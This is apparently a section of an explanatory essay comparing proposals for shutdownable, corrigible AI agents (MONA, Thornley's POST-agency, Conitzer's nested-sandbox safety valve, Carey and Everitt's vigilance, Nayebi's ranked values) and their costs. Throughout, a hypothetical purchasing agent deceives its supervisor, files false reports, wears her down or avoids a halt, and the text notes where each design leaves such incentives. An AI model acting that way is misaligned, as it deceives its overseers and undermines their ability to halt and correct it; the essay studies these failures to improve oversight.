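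### Training one step at a time

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed another approach, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. If an AI flatters its overseer for months and then receives a generous approval, training can strengthen the flattery. MONA reinforces each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, which depends on whether the step looks sensible for the future.

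Training with a short horizon works best against slow forms of influence. A purchasing agent trained this way gains little from gradually changing its supervisor's preferences or wearing down her resolve, because the benefits arrive long after the step that caused them. But giving her a false belief can earn approval at once. If she approves a step because the agent described it misleadingly, training reinforces the description. Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example similarly shows that a short horizon can favour influence that works immediately.

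The method also limits what the agent can learn. An overseer has to recognise a good step before seeing its results, so the agent won't learn a strategy that works well but looks pointless to her. Some of the most useful strategies an agent could discover may be of this kind.

### No preference between short and long runs

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A purchasing agent trained this way would care about orders but not about how long it runs. It would prefer a full quarter with 100 orders to one with 90, and a halted quarter with 40 orders to one with 30, but would have no preference between the full quarter with 100 and the halted one with 40.

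Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between those two quarters, one extra order in the full quarter would make it prefer the full quarter. An agent that lacks a preference may still lack one after the extra order. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music usually still can't after hearing that the law firm pays slightly more.

Thornley combined this with a principle he called Timestep Dominance, by which an agent rejects an option if another does at least as well at every possible run length and better at some. Suppose preparing a false report reduces the purchasing agent's score from 100 to 95 in a full quarter and from 40 to 38 in a halted one. Honesty scores higher at both lengths, so the agent reports honestly. The false report would still make a full quarter more likely, but this doesn't count in its favour. Thornley's 2025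 paper proves a stronger result, that under some further conditions the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained such agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agents moved around small grids and learned to pursue their goal well at each length while choosing between lengths at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to more complex agents and to language models. According to the team's summary, *Towards shutdownable agents*, the chance that a model would influence its shutdown in situations unlike those it had trained on fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

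The design removes the agent's incentive to deceive or exhaust a supervisor to prolong a run, but she can still oppose the agent in ways that don't change the run's length. Suppose she never halts it but refuses 20 of its 100 orders, and a false report would get them all approved. The quarter lasts equally long either way, so the agent still gains 20 orders by breaking the honesty rule. The design also does less when manipulation takes no effort. An agent with no preference about run length won't give anything up to avoid a halt, but it has no reason to refrain from manipulation that requires no sacrifice.

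### Wanting to be shut down

An agent that wanted to be shut down would have no reason to prevent it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have explored this idea, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a version in which shutdown is the AI's primary goal and useful work is its second-best option. The design depends on making shutdown hard enough to achieve that an ordinary system does useful work instead, but easy for a dangerously capable one.

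Conitzer's design puts the AI in two nested sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, and breaking out of it gives the AI access to a shutdown button. Any dangerous ability should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, the designers might set up a website that lets the AI out after a single visit, so an AI with unrestricted web access could shut itself down at once. They might also let the AI out for solving puzzles about what people believe and want, which should be easier than manipulating real people.

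An agent that wants to be halted gains from anything that makes its supervisor more willing to halt it, so it might frighten her, as an agent given too much credit for halts would. Conitzer answers that an AI able to manipulate people should find it easier to solve the puzzles and leave that way. But he admits that designers may misjudge which of the two is easier. He also mentions a variant in which people promise to shut the AI down in return for good work. This AI would gain by making them believe its work was good, so it would again have an incentive to deceive them.

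He gives an informal proof that the design would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous AI, under four assumptions:

- The designers anticipate every dangerous ability, and a weaker version of each is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Abilities grow gradually enough for the designers to test an AI at this weaker level first.
- That AI does press the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

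Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to show what would have to go right. The last assumption depends on the overseers' resolve. An AI that keeps shutting itself down does no work, so its developers would be tempted, without anyone manipulating them, to strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI stopped escaping.

Other problems arise when the AI does not succeed right away. A language model that has learned to complete every objective it receives might postpone its shutdown until it has finished the second task. If an AI takes several years to solve the puzzle, people who have come to depend on it will suddenly lose it. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

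### Requiring that the supervisor stay in control

Carey and Everitt start from the human's side of the relationship. Their definition of a controllable agent has three requirements, and one of them, which they call vigilance, is an exact condition on the human. In symbols, if

E[U | what she knows] < E[U with shutdown | what she knows]

then she must ask for a shutdown. Here U is her own utility, and the expectation takes into account how the agent really behaves. This detail excludes much deception. If the purchasing agent reports that the storeroom is half empty whatever is in it, the report is no evidence at all, and a supervisor who relies on it to leave the agent running may fail the condition. A supervisor who knows that a halt is needed and is too tired to ask for one fails it as well.

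The condition protects her judgement directly, which none of the indifference designs does. It does not protect her other preferences, as in the case of the AI that cures cancer.

Carey and Everitt also considered an agent that gets the right result without being under the user's control. Their chatbot manipulates the user's request and does the opposite of what the user asks, yet it shuts down whenever that would truly benefit the user, because it has worked out what the user values. But if the user simply came to want obedience, the chatbot would be no use to them. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent still lets people have their way after such a change, as long as the change leaves them vigilant, if and only if it obeys them and keeps them vigilant.

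Carey and Everitt propose building the agent to maximise its ordinary reward subject to all three requirements. This is difficult because vigilance and safe shutdown both refer to the human's true utility, and designers who could write that down would have much less need for oversight. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, using interpretability tools to detect lies, and favouring actions with small or reversible effects, but warn that these may fall short because the definition requires the human to be vigilant with probability one.

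### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, gives an agent five separate scores and ranks them strictly:

1. Waiting for approval before acting.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
5. Doing the task, with an upper limit on the reward.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the scores above it. Suppose the five weights are 100, 60, 50, 25 and 1, the task score runs from −1 to 1, and the truth score is 1 for honesty and −1 for any false statement. A lie then lowers the agent's total by 50 × 2 = 100 points and can gain it at most 2 points on the task. The aversion worth 30 orders was outweighed in the year-long job because the gain grew with the stakes, which the limit on the task score prevents here.

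The task score still favours lies that would raise it, so the design outweighs the pressure to lie but doesn't remove it. The definitions also matter as much as they did for a penalty. Nayebi's truth score checks whether each statement is true of the world and of what the agent has observed, so a report that truthfully describes the urgent purchases but omits the full storeroom would pass. Nayebi answers that the score for avoiding irreversible effects blocks true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes, but a quarter of wasteful spending may not be irreversible.

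The score for the off switch has a similar gap. It measures whether a halt would work if the human ordered one, but not whether she is willing to order it. The highest-ranked score might even make her less willing, because an agent that waits for approval before every action will send many requests. The proof that people benefit from the arrangement assumes that they stay vigilant.

Nayebi also proves that small errors in learning the scores lead to a proportionally small chance of a breach, but says the framework is not ready for current language models. Nobody has yet shown how to train a model to keep five such scores separate.

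### What the designs cost

Thorstad argues that some of these designs impose a high "safety tax", meaning they reduce an agent's performance for the sake of safety. He criticizes Thornley's approach, comparing its agents to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he'd rather keep the money whether or not the authorities jail him. The man overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. In the same way, an agent that does its best for each length of time it might run overlooks that it could do more good by running longer.

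His example is a small grid in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality with the formula −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length), which is highest when every length is equally likely. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer run nine times out of ten scores 0.47. They measure usefulness as the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of that length.

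If the short game offers one coin and the long one offers ten, an agent that always extends the game collects ten coins, while a fully neutral one collects 5.5 on average. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because each collects everything available in the time it has. If the long game offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would give up about 500 on average and still have a perfect score. Cullen and colleagues reported that their agents scored 11% higher on usefulness in one comparison and 18% higher in another, but this doesn't resolve Thorstad's objection, because the measure leaves out the loss he describes. Thorstad acknowledges that the researchers know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

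Being neutral about how long it runs makes an agent less useful, and the loss is greater when the agent controls the length of the run itself. If the company renews the purchasing agent's contract each quarter, it loses little when the agent doesn't care about renewal. But suppose the agent has to file the renewal form itself, and an extra quarter would bring 100 more orders. A neutral agent would file the form only half the time and forgo 50 orders on average. The loss would be greater still with a robot that must recharge its own battery. Developers would have to train such robots to treat staying charged as part of the task, without also training them to stay on when someone wants them off.

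The other designs have drawbacks too. An indifferent agent is attractive because it behaves normally until someone halts it, but its wild gambles would lead to large losses. Conitzer's AI may waste effort trying to escape before it starts work, though he thinks designers can make it give up quickly. Nayebi's agent waits for approval even when its supervisor is asleep.

Thorstad's broader complaint is that developers may be accepting this loss of performance because they have misdiagnosed the problem. If models mostly stop when clearly asked, a design that makes them worse at long tasks isn't worth using. He seems to be right about an agent that only answers questions, because it has almost nothing to gain from avoiding a halt. But manipulation by an agent with a year-long target and a single review could do much more harm, so some loss of performance may be worth accepting.

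### What rules and checks still have to do

Even an imperfect design makes ordinary rules easier to enforce. Suppose training gets the compensation for halts slightly wrong, so that a halt is worth 94 orders to the purchasing agent instead of 100. A false report that cuts the chance of a halt by 40 percentage points now gains the agent 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 orders instead of 24. If the company catches one false report in five, a penalty of more than 12 orders will deter the agent, compared with 120 before.

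If a design removes only the agent's incentive to resist being halted, the agent can still gain just as much from approvals and ratings, so the company still needs records that the agent can't edit and penalties for misleading reports. The company also needs to check whether training has produced the design it intended. The stop-request tests of Biyani and colleagues can do part of this by detecting agents that keep working after a request to stop.

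Nayebi proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent that an attacker has tampered with, whether the agent will ever escape control. Checks over a limited number of steps are feasible, and Nayebi recommends layers of incentives, detection and response for what those checks can't cover.

People also have to define what a halt means. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is ordered to shut down while putting up a building. Dropping a crane's controls could injure someone, but safely dismantling the site could keep the agent running for days. The purchasing agent raises the same problem on a smaller scale if halting it leaves forty deliveries on the road with nobody to receive them.

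Few of these designs give the agent a reason to protect its supervisor's attention. If the agent has no such reason, the company has to protect it by capping approval requests and giving her enough time to read the reports.
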